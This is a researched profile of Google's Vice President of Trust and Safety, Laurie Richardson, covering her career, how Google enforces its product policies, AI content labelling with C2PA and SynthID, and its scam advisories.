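# Laurie Richardson, Google's Vice President of Trust and Safety: career, role and public statements

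## From law and the US Treasury to Google

Laurie Richardson is Google's Vice President for Trust and Safety and is in charge of the rules on how people may use the company's products. Google's *Laurie Richardson*, a biography on the company blog, describes her as the leader of the global team that protects users and platforms from abuse. Abuse here means using a product to deceive, exploit or harm people, for example by sending a phishing email or advertising a bank that does not exist. She came to Google from the US Treasury, where she worked under President Barack Obama. Since 2024, much of what Google has told the public about AI-generated media and online scams has appeared under her name.

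Trust and safety is the work of setting, enforcing and explaining the rules that stop people from using a product to harm others. Jackson (2025), in *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future*, a podcast from Tech Policy Press, describes a professional field made up of the people who develop, oversee and enforce social media policies and community guidelines. At Google the work also covers email and maps. Each rule has to be precise enough that thousands of reviewers will decide the same case the same way. Staff also have to find violations, choose between removing a post and closing an account, and hear appeals. Canegallo (2019), who then held Richardson's current post, described the job in *Meet the teams keeping our corner of the internet safer* as drawing enforceable rules along "much-debated lines", balancing free expression against the need to deal with egregious content.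 Jackson reports that many scholars and advocates think the field has reached a turning point, mostly for the worse.

Richardson has two published biographies, each only a few sentences long. Google's covers only her current job. The fuller one is from the International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES), a non-profit that supports elections around the world. She joined its board in 2023. The IFES biography lists two earlier positions, one at Google and one at the Treasury, without dates. Neither biography mentions her education or her career before the Treasury, including any work as a lawyer.

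Richardson's Treasury job was one level below those that require Senate confirmation. Nominees for those posts answer a questionnaire about their schooling and past employers, and much of it usually becomes public. Richardson would have filed a financial disclosure report, on which senior appointees name their recent outside employers, but federal law requires agencies to destroy these reports after six years unless they are still needed for an investigation. Hers would have passed that limit by about 2023.

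### The Treasury

IFES gives her Treasury title as chief of staff. Official lists put her one step lower.

The Government Publishing Office's *Plum Book* (2016), a catalogue of federal jobs that an administration can fill without open competition, lists a Laurie F. Richardson as the Treasury's Deputy Chief of Staff, directly below Chief of Staff Christian Andrew Weideman. Its data are as of 30 June 2016. Nothing in the entry ties this Richardson to Google, but the name, department and administration match those of Google's Laurie Richardson, and the title nearly does, so they are very likely the same person.

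The codes beside her name mark a noncareer appointment in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of federal managers. That made her a political appointee, so the administration could dismiss her at any time and she could expect to leave when it ended.

Her start date is less certain. GPO's *Congressional Directory for the 114th Congress* (2016), dated February of that year, lists Weideman as chief of staff and Adewale Adeyemo as deputy, and doesn't list Richardson in that office. Together, the two lists suggest that she replaced Adeyemo between February and June 2016, though she may have started a little earlier because printed directories lag behind events. Neither list rules out that she held another Treasury job first.

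A Treasury chief of staff runs the Secretary's immediate office. The job has little formal authority of its own, and most of its power comes from the Secretary. The chief of staff decides which papers and people reach the Secretary, gets offices to settle disputes before they reach the Secretary, and checks that the department carries out the Secretary's decisions. In February 2016 the office also included an executive secretary, who usually manages the flow of documents, and a White House liaison, who usually handles political appointments, according to GPO. A deputy chief of staff does whatever part of the chief's work the chief delegates. Jacob Lew, the Secretary at the time, had himself been White House chief of staff in 2012 and 2013.

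The Treasury's work included tax policy, government borrowing, economic sanctions and, through the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, tracing illicit money. No public document shows which of these subjects Richardson handled, and a deputy chief of staff could have spent the year on almost any of them. Any link between her time there and her later work on scams is therefore speculation.

Richardson could have become chief of staff after the Plum Book's cut-off date, but only within a narrow period. Weideman already had the post in February 2014, according to that year's edition of the directory (GPO, 2014). *Chris Weideman*, a biography from Lazard, the investment bank where Weideman is now general counsel, lists senior Treasury roles from 2010 to 2017, "including as Deputy General Counsel and then Chief of Staff", which suggests that Weideman remained chief of staff to the end. The Trump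 administration's first appointee became chief of staff on 23 January 2017, according to *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (Miller, 2017). For the IFES title to be exact, Richardson would have had to take over, perhaps in an acting capacity, during the last half-year of the Obama administration.

That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that somebody dropped the word "deputy" while shortening a biography. Deputy chief of staff is the title that an official record supports, so it is the one to use until a better document turns up. Based on these dates, she held it for about a year at most.

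### Google

Neither biography gives a date for her move to Google. IFES places it after her time in the Obama administration, which ended on 20 January 2017, and she was running Trust and Safety by October 2023, when IFES announced her election to its board. Her earlier work at Google therefore falls between those dates.

Her only recorded earlier job at Google was as Vice President for Strategic Response and a senior adviser to the chief executive, according to IFES. The chief executive throughout that period was Sundar Pichai, who took over in 2015. Neither biography explains what "strategic response" covered. Companies often give such titles to people who handle problems too large or too awkward for a single department, and her advisory role would be consistent with that. Neither biography mentions a more junior position before it, although people rarely join a company of Google's size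 as a vice president.

Although IFES is independent of Google, its account of Richardson's Google career probably comes from her or from Google, because a non-profit usually prints the biography that a new director or the director's employer sends in. The account is good evidence for her job titles at Google, which either would know, but weaker evidence for her Treasury title, which a government list contradicts.

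The trust and safety organisation that Richardson went on to lead had developed in close contact with Google's lawyers. Stanford Law School's *Kent Walker* (2017) lists Walker as Google's Senior Vice President for Legal, Policy, Trust & Safety, and Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm. Walker, a former federal prosecutor, was thus responsible for Google's legal affairs, its dealings with governments and its content policies. This grouping made a background in government an obvious qualification for running trust and safety.

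Kristie Canegallo had that background. She wrote in February 2019 that she had joined Google a year earlier to lead the organisation, and HSToday, a homeland security news site, gives her tenure as 2018 to 2021. She had worked in the Bush and Obama administrations from 2005, first as a civilian at the Department of Defense, including in Iraq and Afghanistan, and then on the National Security Council staff. From 2014 to 2017 she was Obama's deputy chief of staff for implementation, in charge of carrying out policies such as the Affordable Care Act. She returned to government in January 2022 as chief of staff at the Department of Homeland Security.

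In mid-2016 both women were deputy chiefs of staff in the same administration, Canegallo at the White House and Richardson at the Treasury. There is no known record of them working together then, or of one helping the other get hired. Both times, Google chose someone whose last government job was getting a large bureaucracy to carry out decisions, rather than an engineer or a specialist in content moderation. This suggests that Google wanted that experience for the post. But two appointments are weak evidence, and Richardson had already worked as a Google executive before she got the job, so the company may simply have promoted someone it knew.

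Judging by published descriptions, Canegallo and Richardson have held the same position. HSToday says Canegallo led the global team that developed and enforced Google's product policies. IFES describes Richardson's role in almost the same words, in the present tense.

Richardson plausibly succeeded Canegallo directly, but this is unconfirmed. No dated announcement of her appointment has surfaced. The earliest dated notice that gives her the title appears to be from IFES, about its board vote of 17 October 2023, nearly two years after Canegallo left. Richardson had therefore started by October 2023 at the latest. She may have taken over immediately, since companies often fill posts at this level without a press release, or someone else may have led the organisation in between, permanently or temporarily.

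### The IFES board

IFES works with election authorities and civic groups in many countries, for example by training election officials and advising on electoral law. Its board unanimously elected Richardson together with Nelson Cunningham, a co-founder of the consultancy McLarty Associates and a former adviser to President Bill Clinton.

The announcement may contain her first published statement as head of Trust and Safety. "Safeguarding technology is critical to strengthening democracy amidst rising authoritarianism," IFES quotes her as saying. She added that new threats to elections were emerging every day, and that she was proud to join an organisation that used technology to support electoral integrity. The statement is typical of a new director and makes no commitments on Google's behalf, but it shows that she was presenting the protection of technology as a matter of democracy as well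 as consumer safety a few months before 2024, a year with many elections.

A seat on this board is not unusual for a technology executive. Ginny Badanes, who leads a Microsoft team that works on elections and civil society, joined it on 1 January 2026. IFES's notice of her appointment is the best available clue to whether Richardson still serves. Richardson is not among the six retiring directors IFES thanks by name, or among the officers the board elected at the same meeting, but the notice does not list the ordinary members who stayed on.

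That silence proves little, because a director can leave between rounds of announcements. Cunningham left the board in 2024 for public service and returned in the January 2026 intake. IFES has also published an undated biography of Richardson. She probably remained a director at the start of 2026, though IFES has not said so.

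## What the head of Trust and Safety at Google oversees

According to IFES, Richardson's team develops and enforces Google's product policies, prevents abuse and works to ensure that Google is "a trusted source of information". Google says the team protects users by developing "the policies and technology" that keep its products safe and reliable. Google's description includes technology, which IFES doesn't mention, but omits enforcement and the quality of information.

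The two descriptions of Google's Trust and Safety organisation probably differ only in wording, and don't reflect a shift from moderators to engineers. Each is about a sentence long, and neither has a date. Engineers and data scientists already worked there in 2019, alongside lawyers and former law enforcement officials, as Canegallo wrote at the time. Enforcement and information quality were still central in February 2025, when Amanda Storey, who runs Trust and Safety in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, answered questions from British MPs. Her testimony, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), is probably the most detailed public account of how the organisation works. It is still a company's description of itself, though the MPs challenged parts of it.

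The size of the organisation is harder to determine. The most recent headcount found is from 2019, when Canegallo wrote of "thousands of people". In an undated interview, apparently from 2025, Storey told the business news outlet EnterpriseAM that she thought Google spent about $1 billion a year on trust and safety. Google also has 16,000 people who rate search results against a 170-page manual but do not remove them. It is unclear whether these raters are part of Richardson's organisation.

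### How a rule becomes a decision

Storey described the work to EnterpriseAM as "philosophy meets Six Sigma", referring to a method that manufacturers use to reduce defects. The work involves deciding what to allow, then enforcing those decisions quickly, billions of times, with few mistakes.

Suppose a fraudster buys an advertisement in which a famous newsreader appears to recommend an investment scheme. The video is a deepfake, AI-made footage of a real person saying something they never said.

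Google first needs a rule that covers fake celebrity endorsements. Its advertising policy prohibits impersonating a public figure, or falsely implying that one endorses a product, to get people's money or personal information. A ban on misleading advertisements would be too vague, because reviewers also see parodies and real paid endorsements by celebrities. Storey told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that her team regularly consults outside experts, and that Google had heard from more than 8,000 people at 150 events in the previous year. Google also has to follow local laws. In parts of the Middle East, for example, it has to block advertisements for gambling and alcohol.

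Google may check who is paying for the advertisement before it runs. Storey calls this prevention, the first of three layers of defence. The check makes it harder for a banned advertiser to return under a new name, though a fraudster with stolen documents may still get through.

The second layer is detection. Across all its products, Google runs classifiers, machine-learning programs that identify content that breaks a rule. They can trigger the removal of high-confidence violations without human involvement. Less certain cases go to human reviewers, whose decisions Google then uses to improve the classifiers. In the newsreader's case, software might detect a famous face next to a promise of guaranteed returns. It would have more trouble determining whether the newsreader had agreed to appear, so a person may have to decide.

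On some Google products, classifiers are the first to detect 95% of the content the company removes, according to Storey. This figure covers only content that Google caught, so it doesn't measure how many fake newsreaders went unnoticed. The other 5% comes from reports by users, governments and "trusted flaggers", who are academic and civil society experts. Storey called user reports noisy because people also flag things they merely dislike.

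Google has been automating this work for years. Canegallo wrote in 2019 that machines were already the first to find most of the terrorist content Google removed, whereas the company had once relied heavily on users to find it. Hate speech was harder to detect automatically because slang and legal standards differ between countries. She expected that to take time, so Google had set up a team of language specialists in the EU.

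Storey's third layer, response, deals with whatever gets past the first two. If the newsreader complained on air, the case might go to what she calls the strategic command team, which handles escalations and real-world incidents. The MPs repeatedly asked how fast Google reacts. Storey said classifiers were often "incredibly quick" but gave no target time.

Google can respond to a violation by removing the advertisement or penalizing the advertiser. Websites that earn money by carrying Google's advertisements get strikes for repeated violations, and can eventually lose that income across the whole site. In 2023 Google stopped 2.1 billion pages from earning money this way, and cut off 395,000 publishers entirely. Google is stricter about impersonation, and since March 2024 its policy has been to suspend advertisers who do it as soon as it detects them, without a warning.

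Storey told EnterpriseAM that Google suspended about 700,000 accounts for celebrity scam advertisements in 2024, and that user reports of such advertisements fell by 90%. She took this as a sign that the tools were working. She is probably right, since so many people are unlikely to have simply stopped complaining. But reports could also fall because deepfakes became more convincing, as people only report the scams they recognise.

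Advertisers can appeal Google decisions they think are wrong. Appeals matter most for honest businesses, such as a broadcaster whose genuine advertisement features its own newsreader. For services such as YouTube, the EU's Digital Services Act also requires an internal complaints process in which qualified staff supervise decisions rather than leaving them to software. The share of appeals that succeed is a better guide to accuracy than the number of removals, because mistaken removals also increase that number.

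### Testing AI products before launch

Google's own generative AI products can produce harmful content, so part of the work has to happen before release. Storey described three places to intervene: the underlying model, including its training data; the application that uses the model, such as a chatbot or search feature; and the output, which Google can label as AI-made.

Storey told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Trust and Safety is responsible for testing at the application stage. Staff set benchmarks and measure how the product performs in different languages and cultures. They also red-team the product, deliberately trying to make it misbehave. For instance, child-safety specialists write prompts as a child would and act out typical situations in which adults abuse children.

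Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February with a foreword signed by Richardson, says the company's Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user). That figure gives some idea of the scale of the effort, but a count of the launches that Google delayed or changed as a result would be more informative.

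Richardson's organisation helps test new Gemini features, but a launch review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves the release of the models behind them. Applications go through central risk reviews by experts and several other forums.

Testing has missed some problems. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, at one point presented debunked figures for average IQ in Pakistan, Kenya and Sierra Leone. Emily Darlington, an MP on the committee, called this racism. Storey agreed that the answer had broken Google's policies, and also accepted a point from the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, that the fix had not come within days. Google has since stopped showing AI Overviews for queries where it finds too little reliable material, which Storey called a "data void". This is better than deleting one bad answer because it also covers questions that nobody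 thought to test.

Trust and Safety took on more of this work in early 2024. That January, WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that Google was restructuring its Responsible Innovation team, a small group that checked internal projects against the company's AI principles. About 90% of the team moved to Trust and Safety, and its founder, Jen Gennai, left it, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Some employees doubted that Google would keep its promises on responsible AI. In April, Google's *Building for our AI future* presented the transfers as part of a larger investment in AI testing. At the same time, the company moved its research division's responsible-AI teams to DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models.

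### What other people run

Storey handles the region with some of the strictest online safety laws, and deals with regulators such as Britain's Ofcom. YouTube has its own trust and safety team, and it is unclear whether that team reports to Richardson. When Darlington asked how much Google had earned from advertisements next to eating-disorder videos, Storey said she did not know and was not a YouTube expert.

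Some related jobs are in other parts of the company. Tom Lue oversees legal affairs, public policy, and the safety and governance of the most advanced AI models at DeepMind, according to Stanford's *Tom Lue*, an undated biography. Zoe Darme was Google's Director for Trust, Knowledge and Information Products in July 2026, when Darme appeared on a podcast listed in Masnick's *trustcon*, a page on the technology news site Techdirt. Darme's job title suggests work on the reliability of information, but it does not establish that Darme works for Richardson. Karen Courington also appears to be a senior trust and safety executive at Google, but her exact duties are unclear.

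Richardson still held the post in February 2026, when Google published the progress report with her foreword. She probably still holds it in December 2026, since no notice of a successor has surfaced. But there has been a reorganisation since February, and no source dated after the reorganisation confirms her position.

### The 2026 reorganisation

In late August 2026, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Woo had reviewed the internal email announcing the change, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as helping someone make a weapon. It also studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically.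 Google planned the move for early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The move came a few weeks after the change in DeepMind's leadership that Google announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

Staff objected, telling managers that the team would lose independence and see less of what the Gemini developers were building. Shopifreaks reported that some asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind and that managers refused. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* and DIGITIMES both described a further worry that the team would become worse at spotting threats.

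Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer would help them shape safety across its models and products. That may be true, but it does not address the objection about independence. A team that finds a dangerous flaw can delay a launch, and it would now belong to the same division as the people who represent Google to governments. The worry about access is easier to test, and the reorganisation matters less if the team can still examine new models as early as before.

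There is no sign that Richardson took over the DeepMind team, or that Trust and Safety gained or lost staff in the move. The move may still have brought the two groups closer together. Trust and Safety was part of global affairs in early 2024, according to Digital Watch. If it still was in 2026, the DeepMind team joined a division that already included Richardson's organisation, which would fit what Google has said about bringing its responsibility teams together.

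### Criticism from outside

The staff who objected did so internally. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) criticized leaders across the field for not speaking up in public. Meta, Google, Microsoft and others had laid off staff, and platforms had weakened rules on hate speech and propaganda. After more than half a year, Platformer's writer was still waiting for a single trust and safety leader to resign, publish an article or talk to a reporter on the record about these changes. The article does not mention Richardson.

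Workers at TrustCon, the profession's annual conference, gave the writer several reasons for the silence. Some feared for their jobs and others for their physical safety. Charlotte Willner, who runs the professional association that organizes the conference, said "nobody is supposed to see you" was the whole point of the industry. Many workers also said their jobs had hardly changed, because new laws were forcing companies to pay attention to child safety.

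Platformer's writer was less reassured by the laws, arguing that the Digital Services Act had helped turn an idealistic profession into a compliance department. The writer feared that trust and safety would end up like human resources, there mainly to protect the company. Storey had told MPs a few months earlier that complying with rules such as Britain's Online Safety Act was core to her team's work. Compliance can still protect people, but it gives executives little reason to go beyond what the law requires, or to object in public when their employer does less than it used to.

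Tom Siegel, who founded Google's trust and safety team, has been more outspoken, though only since leaving. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown in AI development in a Reuters interview, which Claims Journal published as *Ex-Google Safety Chief Warns AI Could Harm Children More Than Social Media* (2026). He said AI companies were releasing features to children without enough safeguards, and that the risks included suicide, psychosis and weaker critical thinking. He considered it unrealistic to expect the industry to solve this without outside help.

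Siegel worked at Google from 2004 to 2019 and left because he thought the industry's progress on safety was levelling off. He now runs the Youth AI Safety Institute, whose backers include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, so competitors of Google help pay for his work. He also criticised Anthropic and OpenAI for weak age checks. His comments were about companies, and he did not single out Richardson.

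Siegel asked Google for a switch to turn off AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search feature, like the existing switch for sexually explicit results. A Google spokesperson replied that parents can already turn off a child's access to the search engine entirely, and that the AI features help children learn. The reply did not address his request for search without AI.

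## Labelling AI-generated media, 2024 to 2026

Most of what Richardson has said in public about AI-generated media concerns provenance, the record of where a picture, video or recording came from and how people have changed it since. To keep that record, she has promoted Content Credentials, which are signed data attached to a file, and SynthID, a watermark hidden in the picture or sound itself. Both come from outside her organisation. An industry coalition writes the standard for Content Credentials, and Google DeepMind developed SynthID. Her part has been to tell the public what Google would do with them, and some of those statements were specific enough to check two years later.

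### Joining C2PA

On 8 February 2024 Google joined the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes the Content Credentials standard. The other members included Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and Sony, according to C2PA (2024). In the coalition's announcement, Richardson said Google was excited to join and to "incorporate the latest version of the C2PA standard". Elsewhere in the announcement, Google was only "actively exploring" how to use the standard in its products.

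Richardson was also cautious in Axios' *Inside the battle to label digital content as AI-generated media spreads*, saying only that "over time there could be some differences" in how people experience Google products. She was clearer about Google's aim, which was to know where content came from and whether anyone had edited it, using a system that resisted tampering and worked across companies.

Richardson gave ABC News no specifics about how Google would apply the technology, according to Saliba (2024) in *Google joins effort to increase transparency online with new digital standard*. But she spoke of an "urgency" because of upcoming elections around the world, a concern she had also raised when she joined the IFES board four months earlier. Fake sexual images of Taylor Swift and a cloned voice of President Joe Biden had recently been in the news.

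That same day, Axios identified the main difficulty, which is that people who make deceptive images have no reason to label them. Honest labels therefore help only if they become common enough to make an unlabelled image look suspicious. Google seemed able to make labels that common, since Android ran on 70% of the world's smartphones and YouTube had 2.5 billion users.

### How Content Credentials work

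Andrew Jenks of Microsoft, who chaired C2PA, compared Content Credentials to an evidence bag when he spoke to ABC News. A police officer seals and signs the bag, and a court can later see everywhere the evidence has been.

When a camera that supports the standard saves a picture, its software records facts about the file, which C2PA calls assertions, such as the device, the time and whether AI was involved. The software also calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. It packs the assertions and the hash into a bundle called a manifest and signs it with a secret key. Only someone with that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

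If the photographer then brightens the picture in a compatible editing program, the program adds and signs its own manifest describing the change. The earlier manifest stays in the record, so a file edited several times carries a chain of signed manifests.

A checker such as Google's Gemini app recalculates the hash, verifies the signatures and looks for the signers on a trust list. Without such a list, a fraudster could create a key named after a well-known camera brand and sign anything with it. After these checks, the app names the signer, for example "Info by Google LLC", and summarises the edits and any use of AI, according to Google's undated help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*.

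Repainting part of the picture in ordinary software breaks the match between the file and the hash, and the app may then report the credentials as invalid. Deleting the data triggers no warning, because the app finds nothing, as it does with any picture that never had credentials. A forger is therefore better off deleting the data than tampering with it. Honest users delete it too, often without noticing. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, file conversion, resizing and screenshots as ways to lose or break it.

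Even when the record is intact, its signature shows who vouched for the file's history but doesn't prove that the history is true. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers had already shown how to sign forged images.

### The September 2024 plans

Google announced its first specific plans seven months after it joined the coalition. Richardson (2024), in *How we're increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA*, wrote that the company had helped develop version 2.1 of Content Credentials. Its stricter requirements for validating a file's history made tampering harder. The new version could do little about the removal of credentials, because a file stripped of them has no history to validate.

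She wrote that "over the coming months" people would be able to use "About this image", a Google feature that gives background on pictures, to see whether AI tools had created or edited an image carrying C2PA data. Google's advertising systems were also starting to take in the data, which the company aimed to use in enforcing key policies. She was less definite about YouTube, writing that Google was "exploring" ways to tell viewers that a video came from a camera and would have more to say later that year.

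Richardson also warned that there was "no silver bullet solution for all content online", and encouraged other services and hardware makers to adopt the standard. In a keynote at a Google summit in Paris the same year, she said that "no one company or institution can do this work alone". She was right, since a label is little use if the next website removes it, but her argument also means that Google would share the blame with others if labelling fails.

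### How SynthID works

In August 2023, DeepMind released a first version of SynthID to a limited number of cloud customers. *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* (Gowal and Kohli, 2023) described it as a watermark embedded in an image's pixels.

After an image generator produces a picture, a separate program called the encoder adds a watermark by changing the pixels by amounts too small for people to see. A matching program, the decoder, later estimates whether a picture contains the watermark. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, other companies can use it with their own models, according to *SynthID-Image* (2025), DeepMind's technical paper. In audio, the watermark is in the sound's frequencies.

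A screenshot copies the pixels, so it usually copies the watermark too. Heavy compression and editing can weaken the signal. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reported that in DeepMind's tests the decoder recognised 99.72% of marked images under worst-case alterations, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. At that setting it wrongly flagged one unmarked image in a thousand. These are strong results, but DeepMind tested a version for outside partners and chose the alterations itself, and someone determined to remove the watermark might try others.

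SynthID is robust but provides less detail than Content Credentials, which can list each edit and who signed for it. A SynthID watermark shows only that a participating AI tool made or altered at least part of the file.

An image without a SynthID watermark may still have been made or edited with AI. It may come from a model that doesn't use SynthID, or from before the model's maker adopted it. Editing may also have degraded the watermark until it can't be detected. According to Google's help page, some AI edits are too small to leave a detectable watermark, and some images are too simple to hold one.

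In November 2025 Google let anyone use the decoder through its Gemini app. By then Google had watermarked over 20 billion pieces of content. In *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, Kohli and Richardson (2025) explained that users could upload an image and ask whether Google AI had made it. Pushmeet Kohli was a DeepMind vice president. Nothing shows which parts he wrote and which Richardson wrote.

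Gemini answers such questions by checking for the watermark and then adding "its own reasoning". This reasoning could help when a picture has no watermark but shows, for example, a hand with six fingers. But one reply can then combine the result of the watermark check with a guess, and a user may not be able to tell them apart.

### Checking two fake images

Suppose someone makes a fake photograph of a flooded city in the Gemini app with Nano Banana Pro, a Google image model whose pictures have carried both C2PA data and SynthID since November 2025. Another fake photograph of the city comes from a model that uses neither method. A second person then posts screenshots of both on social media.

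| File | Content Credentials check | SynthID check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini image, original file | Made with AI, signed by Google | Watermark detected |
| Gemini image, screenshotted and reposted | No credentials | Watermark probably detected |
| Image from the other model, before or after the screenshot | No credentials | No watermark |
| Real photograph from a phone without Content Credentials | No credentials | No watermark |

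The screenshot is a new file, so it lacks the Gemini image's signed history. The watermark probably survives, and Google advises users to crop a screenshot tightly around the picture to have the best chance of detecting it. Even then, the result can't show whether AI generated the whole scene or only added water to a real street.

The other fake gives the same results as the real photograph, and improving either check would not change that, because the file contains nothing for them to detect.

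Google's help page explains missing watermarks badly. It says that if Gemini detects no SynthID watermark, Google AI did not create or edit the image, but further down it says that the watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. OpenAI is more careful, and its checking tool gives no definite conclusion when it finds no signal.

### What Google delivered

By late 2026, Google had kept most of its promises about SynthID. Its record on Content Credentials, the main subject of Richardson's 2024 post, was more mixed.

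The clearest delay was in Search. In September 2024, Richardson promised that C2PA information would appear there within months. On 19 May 2026, Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*, a post she signed with Kohli, announced that Content Credentials checks would come to Search and Chrome "in the coming months". SynthID checks for images arrived in Search that day. Google may have shown some C2PA data in "About this image" before the post, but it is unclear whether the broader check had reached Search by December 2026.

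Since November 2025, Google has attached C2PA data to images that advertisers generate with Nano Banana Pro in Google Ads. This is related to, but different from, its 2024 goal of using such data to help enforce its advertising policies. Neither of Richardson's later posts on labelling mentions that goal. Google may be using the data for enforcement without publicizing it, since describing its methods would help deepfake fraudsters evade them.

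YouTube introduced a "captured with a camera" label on schedule in October 2024, for videos whose Content Credentials support it. The label depends on creators using compatible equipment and software. The May 2026 post mentions only YouTube's labels for AI-generated content, a kind of label that already existed when Google joined the coalition.

Google went further on phones than Richardson had promised in 2024. According to the May post, the Pixel 10 was the first smartphone to add Content Credentials to images in its built-in camera app, and video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 was due to follow within weeks. Meta also planned to label camera-made pictures on Instagram, including those from Pixel phones. Axios thought this kind of honest labelling would have to become common. But the post names only Google's own phones, a small part of the Android market that made Google's membership look important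 in 2024.

In November 2025, Kohli and Richardson wrote that Google would "over time" let people check content from outside its own products. Six months later, the Gemini app began reading other companies' Content Credentials. It accepts only version 2.2 and later, which excludes files signed under version 2.1, the version Richardson promoted in 2024.

SynthID has spread faster. Nvidia signed up in 2025. The May 2026 post added OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Kakao and ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) added Apple in July. OpenAI's participation matters most because it is one of Google's main competitors and its image tools are widely used. OpenAI started with images and extended the watermark to audio in July.

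On 7 October 2026, Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that anyone could use SynthID Detector, a website that Google had previously limited to testers. Richardson did not sign the post. The site recognises watermarked media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow "soon". ElevenLabs isn't on the list, although detecting cloned voices is one of the more obvious uses for such a tool. According to Google's help page, Gemini recognises only Google's own watermarked content. If that is still true, the Gemini app could miss a watermarked OpenAI picture that the website would detect.

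Google's May post gives a total of over 100 billion watermarked images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. By October, the company's figures had risen to more than 180 billion and 240,000 years, according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026). These totals mainly reflect how much media AI tools now produce. The increase is roughly 500 to 600 million images and videos a day, compared with about a million daily checks. Few of those images need checking because most deceive nobody, but the number of checks is a better measure of whether people use the system.

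Hanna (2026) wrote in *Introducing Credentio* in August that nearly 40 Google products supported the Content Credentials standard and had together processed tens of billions of AI-generated files.

Regulation probably drove some of this progress. Google signed the EU's code of practice on labelling AI-generated content in July 2026, and OpenAI cited the EU's AI Act when it extended its labelling to text in October.

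### Lost labels and labels nobody sees

The day after the May announcement, The Verge published an assessment of both systems, *It's make or break time for AI labeling systems* (Weatherbed, 2026). Weatherbed had often found that OpenAI's C2PA data disappeared when people posted images to other platforms. OpenAI had warned on a help page that such data was "not a silver bullet", the same phrase Richardson had used two years earlier. Weatherbed had rarely seen anyone expose a fake with C2PA, but recalled several cases in which fact-checkers had used SynthID, despite its smaller reach.

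Google addresses the problem of lost labels by using both methods together. Kohli has said that DeepMind designed SynthID assuming people would attack any widely used detector, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID*. Using both methods is a good approach for images from Google and its partners, but watermarks vary in quality. In July 2026, Reuters found that Meta's separate checker missed some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped, as Constantin reported.

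Google has a weaker answer to the complaint that viewers seldom see labels. Putting checks in Chrome and Search helps on websites that display no labels, as Weatherbed acknowledged, but people still have to suspect an image before they check it, and those convinced by a fake are the least likely to check. Axios made a similar point in 2024, noting that the people most likely to share misinformation are often the least likely to notice labels.

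Automatic labels would reach those people. In May Google announced a detection service that other companies can build into their products, for instance to label AI-generated posts in a feed. Google was launching it with a group of partners, and each platform decides whether to show users the results.

Wider labelling also has drawbacks. Instagram angered photographers by putting AI labels on pictures they said they had taken themselves. Fortune warned that C2PA data can include a photograph's time and location, and links to identity systems, without the user realising it. Users may also be pressured into attaching the data if platforms come to treat unlabelled pictures as less trustworthy.

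Weatherbed's broadest objection was that Google had made itself "both the supplier and the solution", selling the technology behind deepfakes along with the means to detect them. Richardson's posts don't address this. Google could reply that other companies would supply image generators if it did not, and that its own at least add a watermark. The makers of many open-source models have no watermarking policy, and Weatherbed doubted that those behind the most harmful deepfakes would adopt one. Google (2026) partly accepted the point in its summary of that month's developer conference, writing that watermarking "only works at scale if more partners decide to watermark" their own content.

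## Warning the public about scams, 2024 to 2026

Labels on AI-generated media do little for people who don't yet suspect a fraud. In November 2024, *A new way we’re helping others track frauds and scams online* (Richardson, 2024) began a series of public notices for them, based on what Google's Trust and Safety staff were seeing. Google published further advisories in May 2025, November 2025 and June 2026. Richardson signed the November 2024 and November 2025 advisories, and Karen Courington, a vice president in Trust and Safety who works on consumer products, signed the one from May 2025. The June 2026 advisory has no known author.

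### The advisories Richardson signed

The 2024 advisory describes five trends. Scammers used deepfakes of public figures to promote investments, giveaways and harmful apps. Others promised huge returns on cryptocurrency, or copied trusted apps and websites, including the login pages of companies' internal systems. Some used cloaking, showing Google's reviewers a different page from the one users saw. Others exploited major events. For instance, sellers falsely claimed links to NASA around the solar eclipse of April 2024, and fake charities collected money after natural disasters.

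These trends overlap, since one fraud can use a fake celebrity, a crypto scheme, a copied website and cloaking together. The six in Richardson (2025), in *Our latest fraud and scams advisory*, are more distinct:

- Fake recruiters charge job applicants a fee, collect their bank details, or get them to install malware disguised as interview software.
- Extortionists flood a business's Google Maps profile with one-star reviews and demand money to stop.
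- Fake AI products promise free or exclusive access to a popular service.
- Malicious apps pose as VPNs, which people install to make their internet connection more private.
- Fraud recovery scammers approach people who have already lost money and offer to get it back for a fee.
- Holiday scammers set up fake shops or send texts demanding a delivery charge.

Richardson gave no figures for how often Google sees these scams. To show the scale of the problem, she cited a survey of 46,000 people in which 57% of adults had experienced a scam in the past year and 23% reported losing money to one.

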